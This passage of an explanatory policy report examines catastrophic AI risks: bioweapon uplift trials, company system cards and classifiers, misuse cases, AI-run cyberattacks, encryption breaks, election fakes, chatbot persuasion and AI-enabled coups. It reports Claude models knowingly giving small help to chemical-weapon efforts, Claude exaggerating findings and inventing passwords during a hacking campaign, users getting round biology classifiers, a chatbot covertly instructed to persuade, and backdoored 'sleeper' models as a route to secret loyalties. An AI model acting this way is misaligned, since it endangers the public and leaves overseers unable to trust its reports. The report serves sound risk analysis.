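This trial cannot show that AI gives no uplift. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also could not study outside the sessions, while a real attacker could practise for years. In other ways the work was easier than a real attack, because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials and simplified some tasks. The main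 limitation now is that the models date from mid-2025, and nobody has published a comparable trial of the much stronger models of late 2026.

### What the companies say about their newest models

The main evidence on newer models is the system card, in which a company reports its tests of a model it is releasing. Anthropic's cards use two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

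In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Claude Mythos 5 model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". The two judgments may not be directly comparable, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a change to the threshold for new weapons.

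The November card, for Mythos 5.2, describes an exercise in which teams of experts had 16 hours to work with the model on two difficult research problems, one on viruses that infect bacteria and the other on rare-earth metals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. The model saved experts weeks of reading and calculation. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was a poor judge of which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

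Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had not said what result would have crossed the threshold. He also doubted these tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Not saying in advance what result would cross the threshold is a serious weakness in a safety test, because the company that wants to sell the model also decides, after seeing the results, whether they are bad enough to matter.

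Amodei's forecast looks partly right. By the end of the two to three years he gave, his own company believed that its best model could help a person with basic training to make a known weapon. That is close to what he predicted, but it is the company's judgment, and the only large laboratory trial found that models from a year earlier helped much less.

### How companies restrict dangerous help

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not always work. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that, when operating a computer in some tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of support to efforts to develop chemical weapons. Anthropic therefore adds classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones.

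Since June 2026 Anthropic has released its most capable model in two forms. The public version, Fable, has strict biology safeguards. When a request looked risky, a weaker model answered it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

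The strict version also hindered ordinary science. In August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable passed to the weaker model by about 85%, though it still barred risky work in virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Risky work is hard to separate from ordinary science because the same knowledge can serve both medicine and weapons. Anthropic gave the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom.

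Other companies have similar policies. OpenAI first published its framework for assessing dangerous abilities, including biological and chemical ones, in December 2023. But a company's safeguards apply only to the models it controls. As Alstott told the senators, once a developer publishes an entire model online, stopping its spread is practically impossible. Rivals can also train a model on Claude's answers, and Anthropic found that such a model can gain dangerous biological abilities without Claude's safeguards.

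### Attempts to use Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, which a military institute was to carry out, would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later used other companies'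 more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models had limited the researcher to its weakest ones, and the company judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a full grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

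The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. The classifiers let most of this work through by design, because Anthropic had built them to keep novices away from known weapons capable of catastrophe. These users were professionals studying new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only through programmes that verify who the user is.

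Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. In 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it regards as adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It presented the cases as evidence that such researchers routinely evade its controls, and said they did not show that an attack was imminent. The New York Times headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, went further than Anthropic's findings. Anthropic had not established that anyone was trying to build a weapon, and it had not blocked all of the work.

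Some readers distrusted the report altogether. The National (2026) quoted a post on X complaining that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The objection is fair, because outsiders would need the withheld details to check the report. Common Dreams quoted Greg Casar, a House Democrat who wants to ban superintelligence, as saying, "Right now, we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction." His point holds even if Anthropic's account is entirely accurate, since the customers it turned away could go to a less careful company.

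### Testing Romney's claim

Romney's claim is about how many people could recreate smallpox, but the risk also depends on how many would want to. One can estimate the number of successful attacks in a decade by multiplying the number of people who want to carry one out by the share who are able to, the share of those who then try, and the share of attempts that succeed.

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the shares of people able to make the pathogen. The shares in the first and last columns are Romney's 100 scientists and his million people, each divided by a world population of 8 billion. The middle column multiplies the first column's share by 1.4, as if the laboratory trial's estimate applied to the whole task.

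| | Without AI | Ability rises 1.4 times | Romney's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with intent | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Share able | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 57 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| Share of those who try | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of a successful attack in the decade | 1 in 400,000 | About 1 in 286,000 | 1 in 40 |

If Romney's figures were right, the danger would be 10,000 times as great, and a 1 in 40 chance of a smallpox attack every decade would justify drastic measures. But these numbers assume that 8,000 people in the world want to carry out an attack, which means only one of the million people he counted as able to do it. He said that "a lot of them are really bad people", and for that to be true, far more than 8,000 people worldwide would have to want to carry out an attack.

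No published experiment supports the 10,000-fold increase Romney described. The trial's estimate of 1.4 was for a single typical task, and small gains could multiply over a long project. If AI made each of five independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, completing all five would be more than five times as likely, which is still far below a 10,000-fold increase. Hong and colleagues saw no sign of gains multiplying, since their estimate for the three core tasks together was about 1.3.

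AI mainly changes the share of people who are able to cause a pandemic. It could also raise the share who try by making an attack look easier, or lower it if people fear that the AI company will report them. It might help more attempts succeed by finding mistakes. If it doubled all three shares, the risk would rise eightfold. It probably has much less effect on how many people want to cause a pandemic.

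The example depends on the assumption that people who want to carry out an attack are no more likely than anyone else to be able to, which may be badly wrong. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists among its members, and people planning an attack would seek whatever help AI could give. States are another exception. In their 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cited in August, the US intelligence agencies judged that several governments probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Those governments already employ experts, so AI is more likely to speed up their work than to make it possible.

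### Are materials and skill the real limit?

Materials are clearly the limit for nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide. Even perfect instructions can't replace this fissile material, so the share of people able to build a bomb stays close to zero however much AI teaches them. Alstott drew the contrast with viruses for Hassan, pointing out that a virus uses the cells of the people it infects to make more of itself.

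Chemical weapons fall between nuclear and biological weapons. Their ingredients are easier to get than fissile material, but they do not copy themselves, so an attacker has to make and deliver enough to reach every victim. Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people when it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. An AI model that helped such a group make a larger amount could lead to many more deaths, but not a pandemic.

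Sceptics say that materials and skill are the limit for biological weapons too. They argue that the instructions have been available for years and few people have managed to use them. Aum Shinrikyo failed with trained scientists, and most of the novices in the laboratory trial failed even though they had the equipment and materials. Anthropic's September report describes a similar case involving conventional weapons. A group in Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket, and the group's test firing still appears to have failed.

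This argument is good against the idea that a chatbot can turn anyone into a bioterrorist, but weaker against the claim that AI raises the risk at all, because information and skill overlap. Much of a laboratory worker's skill is knowing what went wrong and what to try next, and people can learn some of that from a model. The AI group in the trial got further, though few of its members finished. Materials are also becoming less of an obstacle, since machines that make DNA to order are getting cheaper and more common.

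The argument is weakest for people who already have a laboratory and trained staff. They may instead lack the rare expertise that Anthropic's second threshold is meant to measure, and we can learn little about them from a trial with novices. This was the group that Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could significantly help if the model had no safeguards.

If the sceptics are right, governments should do more to guard the materials. Alstott and Murdick disagreed about how much the information from AI mattered, but both wanted companies that make DNA to screen their orders for dangerous sequences. Allen warned that existing controls rely mainly on lists of known pathogens, while AI might help someone design a pathogen that isn't on any list. He wanted the government to fund research into recognising dangerous sequences that nobody has seen before.

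## Cyberattacks on critical systems

An AI agent can do much of the work of a cyberattack itself, and the attack needs no pathogen, laboratory or fissile material. In biology, an AI model can only advise someone who then has to do the work by hand. The evidence of uplift is therefore stronger for hacking than for weapons. But most cyberattacks are thefts, extortion or spying that kill nobody, so proof that AI makes hacking easier does not establish that it could cause a catastrophe.

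### When an attack becomes a catastrophe

Two cyberattacks in 2017 spread quickly and caused widespread damage. In May, a self-copying program called WannaCry locked computers in about 150 countries within days. It disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts, which canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments. In June, another program, NotPetya, spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. Neither attack caused mass deaths, largely because the programs destroyed data rather than machinery, and people could work on paper while they rebuilt their systems.

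Attacks with physical effects are rarer. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment manually. A power cut of several weeks would be far more dangerous, because water pumps need electricity and hospitals need both water and electricity.

Failures are also worse when they happen together. Suppose a city has five hospitals, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of losing its computers on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all five is 1 in 10 billion, so ambulances can almost always go somewhere else. But if all five hospitals' computers depend on one supplier, and that supplier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing that day, the chance of losing them all is at least 1 in 1,000. These numbers are invented, but hospitals do share suppliers. In 2024 criminals attacked Change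 Healthcare, a medical claims processor, and disrupted payments and prescriptions across the United States.

### How senators have raised the danger

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, raised AI-assisted hacking at an Intelligence Committee hearing he chaired on 19 September 2023. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Warner thought AI could help programmers find their own errors but could help attackers just as easily. He worried that it would lower the barrier for "formerly second tier cyber powers" and make the strongest states more capable.

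By July 2026, Sen. Mark Warner wanted the government to test the most advanced models before release. In prepared remarks quoted in Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026), he argued that the worst national security failures often come "when we recognize a threat but fail to act". His proposals would also change how the government identifies and discloses AI-related software flaws, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026).

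That month the Commerce Committee held a hearing on AI and telecommunications networks, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted the federal government to lead testing of frontier models, using the national laboratories and experts in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security. She rejected proposals to let companies certify their own models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* also quotes her as saying people had not heard enough about "how dangerous the cyberattack universe is".

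Her witness Asad Ramzanali, of Vanderbilt University, agreed about testing, but his first recommendation was to strengthen the infrastructure itself. He feared a future in which attacks on banks, hospitals and telephone networks became "commonplace". Such attacks would be very damaging, but he was describing a steady run of harms rather than a single catastrophe.

Cantwell's case for the national laboratories is strongest for nuclear and biological weapons, where government scientists know things that companies do not. For hacking, the government's main expertise is at the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects classified networks. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, called the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models for hacking risks.

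Intelligence agencies and companies gave more urgent warnings in the summer of 2026. In June, a joint body of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned of AI-enabled attacks on advanced systems and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months," according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies said organisations had a similar period to prepare. Hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell security products, and a forecast of "months" is too vague to prove wrong.

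### Testing Warner's example

Warner's example of the danger is an AI tool that takes over a hospital or a water system. For this to cause mass harm, each of the following would have to be true:

| Condition | Hospital | Water system |
|---|---|---|
| The tool gets in | Likely at some hospitals, since criminals have often done it without AI | Likely at some utilities, especially small ones with no security staff |
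| It reaches something people's health depends on | Records and laboratory systems are enough to delay treatment | It has to reach the controls for pumps and chemicals, which a careful utility keeps apart from its office computers |
| Staff cannot work around it | Paper records, spare equipment and transfers to other hospitals all fall short | Operators miss the alarms or cannot run the plant by hand |
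| The harm lasts long enough | Hours may be enough for emergency patients | Unsafe water reaches homes before anyone tests it or warns the public |
| It happens in many places at once | Many hospitals share software or a supplier | The attacker reaches many of roughly 150,000 separate US public systems |

The first four conditions have already been met in a hospital case that did not involve AI. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. One of the hospital trusts later confirmed that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

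The best-known American water case is much weaker evidence. In February 2021, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that an intruder had sharply raised the amount of a caustic chemical in the town's water. An operator noticed and reversed the change at once, and officials said other checks would have caught it before the water reached anyone. A former city manager later said an employee had probably made the change by mistake.

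An attack on one hospital or town could kill people, but mass casualties would probably require attacking many sites at once, which is where AI could make the most difference. Water systems differ, so human attackers have to spend time learning about each one. If AI agents could do that work at hundreds of utilities at once, those differences would offer much less protection. Nobody has publicly shown that agents can do this to working control systems, and breaking into an office network doesn't prove that they can.

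Utilities could also make the second condition easier to meet by connecting AI to their own controls. Water Online's *AI Governance Policy Starter Template For Water And Wastewater Utilities* advises them to decide who is accountable and how to protect control equipment before they adopt AI.

### What attackers have done with AI agents

Two cases from 2025 show how much of an attack people can hand over to AI. In August, Anthropic warned that AI was enabling cybercrime, as The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported. The company had found one criminal using its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Without the agent, an attack on this scale might have needed a team.

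In November 2025 Anthropic reported a larger campaign, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to try to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. But Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

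As with Anthropic's biology cases, outsiders could not check most of the details. These are also only the attacks Anthropic caught. An attacker running a downloaded model on private computers would not appear in any company's report. Both groups wanted data or money, and neither tried to injure anyone. The cases are good evidence that AI reduces the labour an attack needs, but they do not show whether it helps with the harder task of causing physical damage.

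### Scores on hacking tests

Researchers measure a model's hacking ability by giving it practice targets and counting how many it breaks into. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that leading models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024.

Companies have since reported much stronger models. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first offer the model's strongest cyber abilities only to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined a "critical" model as one that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on such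 systems from a general instruction. If that definition still applied in September, then by OpenAI's account Astra could meet the first condition in Warner's example at targets far better protected than a small water utility.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, to make the model worse at hacking. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the improvement.

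One likely reason is that hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot did not want to remove. The company also published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), so anyone with enough computing power can now train the filtered material back in. Filtering might still deter unskilled users.

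A high score on a cyberattack test overstates the danger in one respect, because practice targets often have no staff watching for intruders and a model that fails can usually try again. At a real utility, a clumsy attempt might alert the operators. Tests can also understate the danger, because a determined attacker may spend more time and money than the testers did.

### Weaknesses in encryption

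Most systems rely on the same few encryption methods to keep messages secret and to check that software comes from its real maker. A practical way to break one of these methods would make thousands of unrelated systems vulnerable at once. AI has recently contributed to progress in this area in two different ways.

The first is better engineering. RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, is secure only as long as nobody can work out which two large prime numbers were multiplied to make a much larger number. Researchers measure their progress on a set of challenge numbers, and the record had stood at 829 bits (binary digits) since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the record was then broken twice. Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached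 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing software to run on the chips used for AI.

Weis concluded that many organisations with large numbers of these chips could now break 1,024-bit keys, which some old systems still use. Most websites that use RSA have 2,048-bit keys. By the standard rough formula for the best published method, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much computing as factoring an 896-bit one, and factoring a 2,048-bit number takes more than 30 billion times as much as the 896-bit one. Faster chips and better software will not make up that difference soon.

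New mathematics could make cryptography easier to break. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks that researchers had found with its Claude Mythos Preview model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. It took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other worked only on a simplified version of AES, the standard method for encrypting stored data. Neither attack affected any system in use.

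On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in some encryption now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Even so, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Cryptographers designed these newer methods to withstand quantum computers, using different mathematics from the older ones.

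Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They gave no details of the methods. Ollie Whitehouse, technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and "valid" but saw no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

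It is unclear how close anyone is to breaking encryption. VandeHei reported that the companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, which goes further than their joint statement. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" was affected. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they had no access to the secret findings, so their judgment is mainly a warning against assuming the worst.

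The NSA's urgency makes sense even if an attack is years away, because replacing encryption also takes years. In June, President Trump gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to convert their own systems in the first half of 2027.

VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause this line of research, partly because it feared China would steal the results. The NSA disputed such reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The companies defended the research in their joint statement, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

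### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

The companies' defence of their research is part of a broader argument that AI will help defenders at least as much as attackers. If attackers can use AI to find a flaw, the software's owner can too. Once the owner has fixed it, nobody can exploit it again, so better tools should eventually leave fewer flaws. The companies that signed the August letter thought AI was "already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

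This argument depends on defenders fixing flaws before attackers use them. There is some evidence that AI can help. In a US government contest that ended in August 2025, automated systems found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 61%, taking 45 minutes on average. But installing a repair often takes longer than writing it. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that WannaCry exploited two months before the attack, and many hospitals had not installed it. A hospital has to check that an update will not interfere with its equipment. AI could speed up some of that checking, but the hospital may still have to switch machines off while patients need them.

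The argument also depends on defenders having models at least as good as the attackers'. Companies can arrange this for a while by giving trusted organisations early access, as OpenAI did with Astra. But a small water utility may have nobody who can use such a model, and attackers can soon download a model nearly as good. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Warner's committee in 2023 that sharing models openly would let more people "remedy potential weaknesses". Open sharing would do that, but it would also give attackers the same models. Theft could end the defenders' lead even sooner.

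The assumption that owners can fix the security flaws they find is the hardest to defend. Phones and web browsers update themselves, so AI may well make their users safer. But pumps, industrial controllers and hospital scanners can stay in service for decades, sometimes after the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates. Owners can disconnect some of this equipment from the internet, but replacing it costs money that small utilities and rural hospitals often lack. AI could therefore make most computers safer while increasing the risk of attack on those whose failure would endanger lives.

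Encryption is a more hopeful case, because replacement methods already exist. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), said there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes, since researchers were still choosing new standards and could discard weak ones. He said this would not hold if AI undermined all the mathematical problems on which encryption depends. New standards also cannot protect messages that spies have already copied, and the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later.

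If old equipment is the main weakness, giving hospitals and utilities money and staff may prevent more harm than testing models, though testing would show how urgently they need the help. The Senate has found it easier to agree on protecting these systems. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that by 1 October 2026 the Senate had passed Warner's health care cybersecurity bill and sent it to the House, while Cruz had blocked Warner's separate AI safety bill.

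## Political destabilisation

Senators of both parties want hospitals and water systems to keep working, but they disagree about what counts as damage to a democracy. Speakers at hearings also tend to run together four dangers that have different causes and would need different remedies:

| Danger | Who raised it in Congress | How it could become a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Deception of voters with AI-made fakes | Senators Amy Klobuchar, Cory Booker and Michael Bennet, in a 2023 bill | A fake changes or discredits a result, the losers refuse to accept it, and the dispute ends in mass violence or the end of free elections |
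| Mass persuasion by chatbots | Hawley and Altman, May 2023 | Whoever controls popular chatbots shifts opinion so far, and for so long, that voters never remove them or their allies |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Marcus, in part, May 2023 | AI does the work of soldiers and officials who might have refused to help, and nobody can remove the group |
| Instability between armed states | Omaar, December 2023 | A nuclear power fears losing its ability to retaliate and strikes first in a crisis |

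### Fakes in the elections of 2024 and 2026

Klobuchar, Booker and Bennet's bill would have required a disclaimer on political advertisements that used AI-generated images or video, according to The Spokesman-Review. According to Hendrix's transcript of the May 2023 hearing, Marcus also warned that "anybody can deny anything" once fabrications become common. A lawyer had told him that defendants were already dismissing plaintiffs' legitimate evidence as made up.

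The 2024 elections gave little support to the fear of a flood of convincing fakes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined every case in WIRED magazine's database, which covered elections around the world. Half were not deceptive, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a reason why so many were not deceptive: influencers and consultants often make their use of AI obvious to limit legal trouble and damage to their reputations. Events fit Marcus's prediction better. Trump falsely said that a real crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters was AI-generated, as PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* recounts.

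Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from the 2024 elections. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argued that people had overestimated AI's influence on the results, because it is hard to reach the right voters and to change many minds. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* replied that there was too little data for a firm conclusion. WIRED's database could include only fakes that somebody noticed, and the cost of making a fake does not measure how many people believed it.

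In 2024, American campaigns had also barely started using AI in their advertising. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in 2026, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). The 2024 total was therefore about $62,000 at most, too little to test what such advertisements can do.

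The 2026 midterms were therefore a better test. By early September the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had found at least 164 political advertisements made or enhanced with AI, 69% of which did not disclose its use. In one of the 164, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, reading out social media posts he had written years earlier. He had never filmed the video, which was labelled "AI-generated" in small type in a corner, The Express Tribune (2026) reported.

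*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Talarico was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year and won. His victory is weak evidence that the fakes had no effect, since he might have won by more without them. Republican groups bought most of the AI advertisements and Republicans lost heavily, but a president's party usually loses seats in the midterms anyway. These results are evidence against a large effect, but a small one is still possible.

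Foreign governments also tried to use AI to spread false information. In October OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 false stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) described tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, in which popular chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

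Experts interviewed for CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) thought the real harm might be deeper divisions and lost trust. This effect is the most relevant to catastrophe, because a democracy can survive misled voters more easily than a losing side that no longer believes any election result. Such distrust does not require AI. The crowd that attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021 believed false claims of election fraud that politicians had spread without it.

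### How far chatbots can change people's minds

At the May 2023 hearing, Hawley asked about research in which language models had predicted how people would answer opinion surveys. He feared that companies, campaigns or foreign governments would use such predictions to steer voters. Altman said one of his greatest concerns was the ability of models to persuade people through "one-on-one" interactive disinformation. Marcus added that a chatbot might manipulate its users without anyone intending it, depending on the data its developer chose to train it on.

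The largest study of this danger supports part of what they said. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models instructed to change their minds on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation averaging about nine minutes. Their opinions moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the AI's side than those of a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would produce a shift of 15.9 points.

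A month later, 36 to 42% of the original effect remained among the participants who were contacted again. If that share held for the average conversation, three to four points of its effect would have lasted.

The evidence gave little support to Hawley's particular fear that AI would persuade people by knowing them well. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point to its persuasive effect. Extra training aimed at persuasion and instructions to use plenty of facts added much more. Using ten times as much computation to train a model added about 1.6 points.

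The most persuasive models were also less accurate. Across the study, 16% of the models' claims were inaccurate, but in the most persuasive conditions almost 30% were. Models in those conditions made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, instead of the usual six or so. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, because when the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that makes as many claims as it can gets a larger share of them wrong.

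Later experiments suggested a greater danger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with opponents who included elite debaters, four of them world champions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reported sizeable effects on people's actions as well as their opinions.

All of these experiments put people in a conversation designed to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the test began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

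- One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.
- Another group used an ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers estimated that the hidden persuasion would shift a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation by 21.

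The hidden campaign failed partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. But low exposure explains only some of the gap between the hidden campaign and the open conversation. If the whole effect came from the 60% who did see a mention, it would be about 0.057 standard deviations for them, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, which suggests that a passing remark persuades much less than an argument.

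This is the best evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change its users' opinions, and Velez and colleagues had chosen an issue on which they expected opinions to be easy to change. It does not rule out an effect large enough to decide a close election. The uncertainty range around the one-point estimate runs from a shift of 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the intended one, and Trump won Michigan in 2016 by about 0.2 points. But to make elections meaningless, one side would need to keep its advantage for years while rival chatbots, news outlets and campaigns failed to cancel it out.

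A company could try open persuasion instead, which works better but is easy to notice. In May 2025, users immediately noticed when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

### Seizing or concentrating power

Marcus told the senators that people who choose a model's training data "will make the rules shaping society". He was talking about influence, but a small group might also use AI to seize control of a government.

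*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest account of how AI might help people seize power. It starts from the fact that those who seize power have always needed many others to obey them. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and state officials, a plotter would need far fewer willing people.

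The paper describes three ways AI could be used to seize power. A head of government could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into models that the army later adopts. A company or government could also keep to itself AI so much more advanced than everyone else's that others could not resist it.

Researchers can test some of the steps towards a coup, though no experiment can measure its probability. In 2024 Hubinger and his colleagues trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, and standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. That makes secret loyalties in AI models technically plausible. Anthropic and OpenAI also have internal models well ahead of their public ones, so some exclusive access already exists. Physical force is still missing, because plotters have to persuade soldiers to obey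 as long as armies consist mainly of people.

Persuasive AI could concentrate power or spread it. Hackenburg and colleagues warned that a powerful organisation with its own training methods could gain a large advantage in shaping opinion. But they also used extra training to raise the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a leading commercial model. If that remains true of newer models, no single group will monopolise persuasive AI, but many more people will be able to misuse it.

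### Instability between nuclear powers

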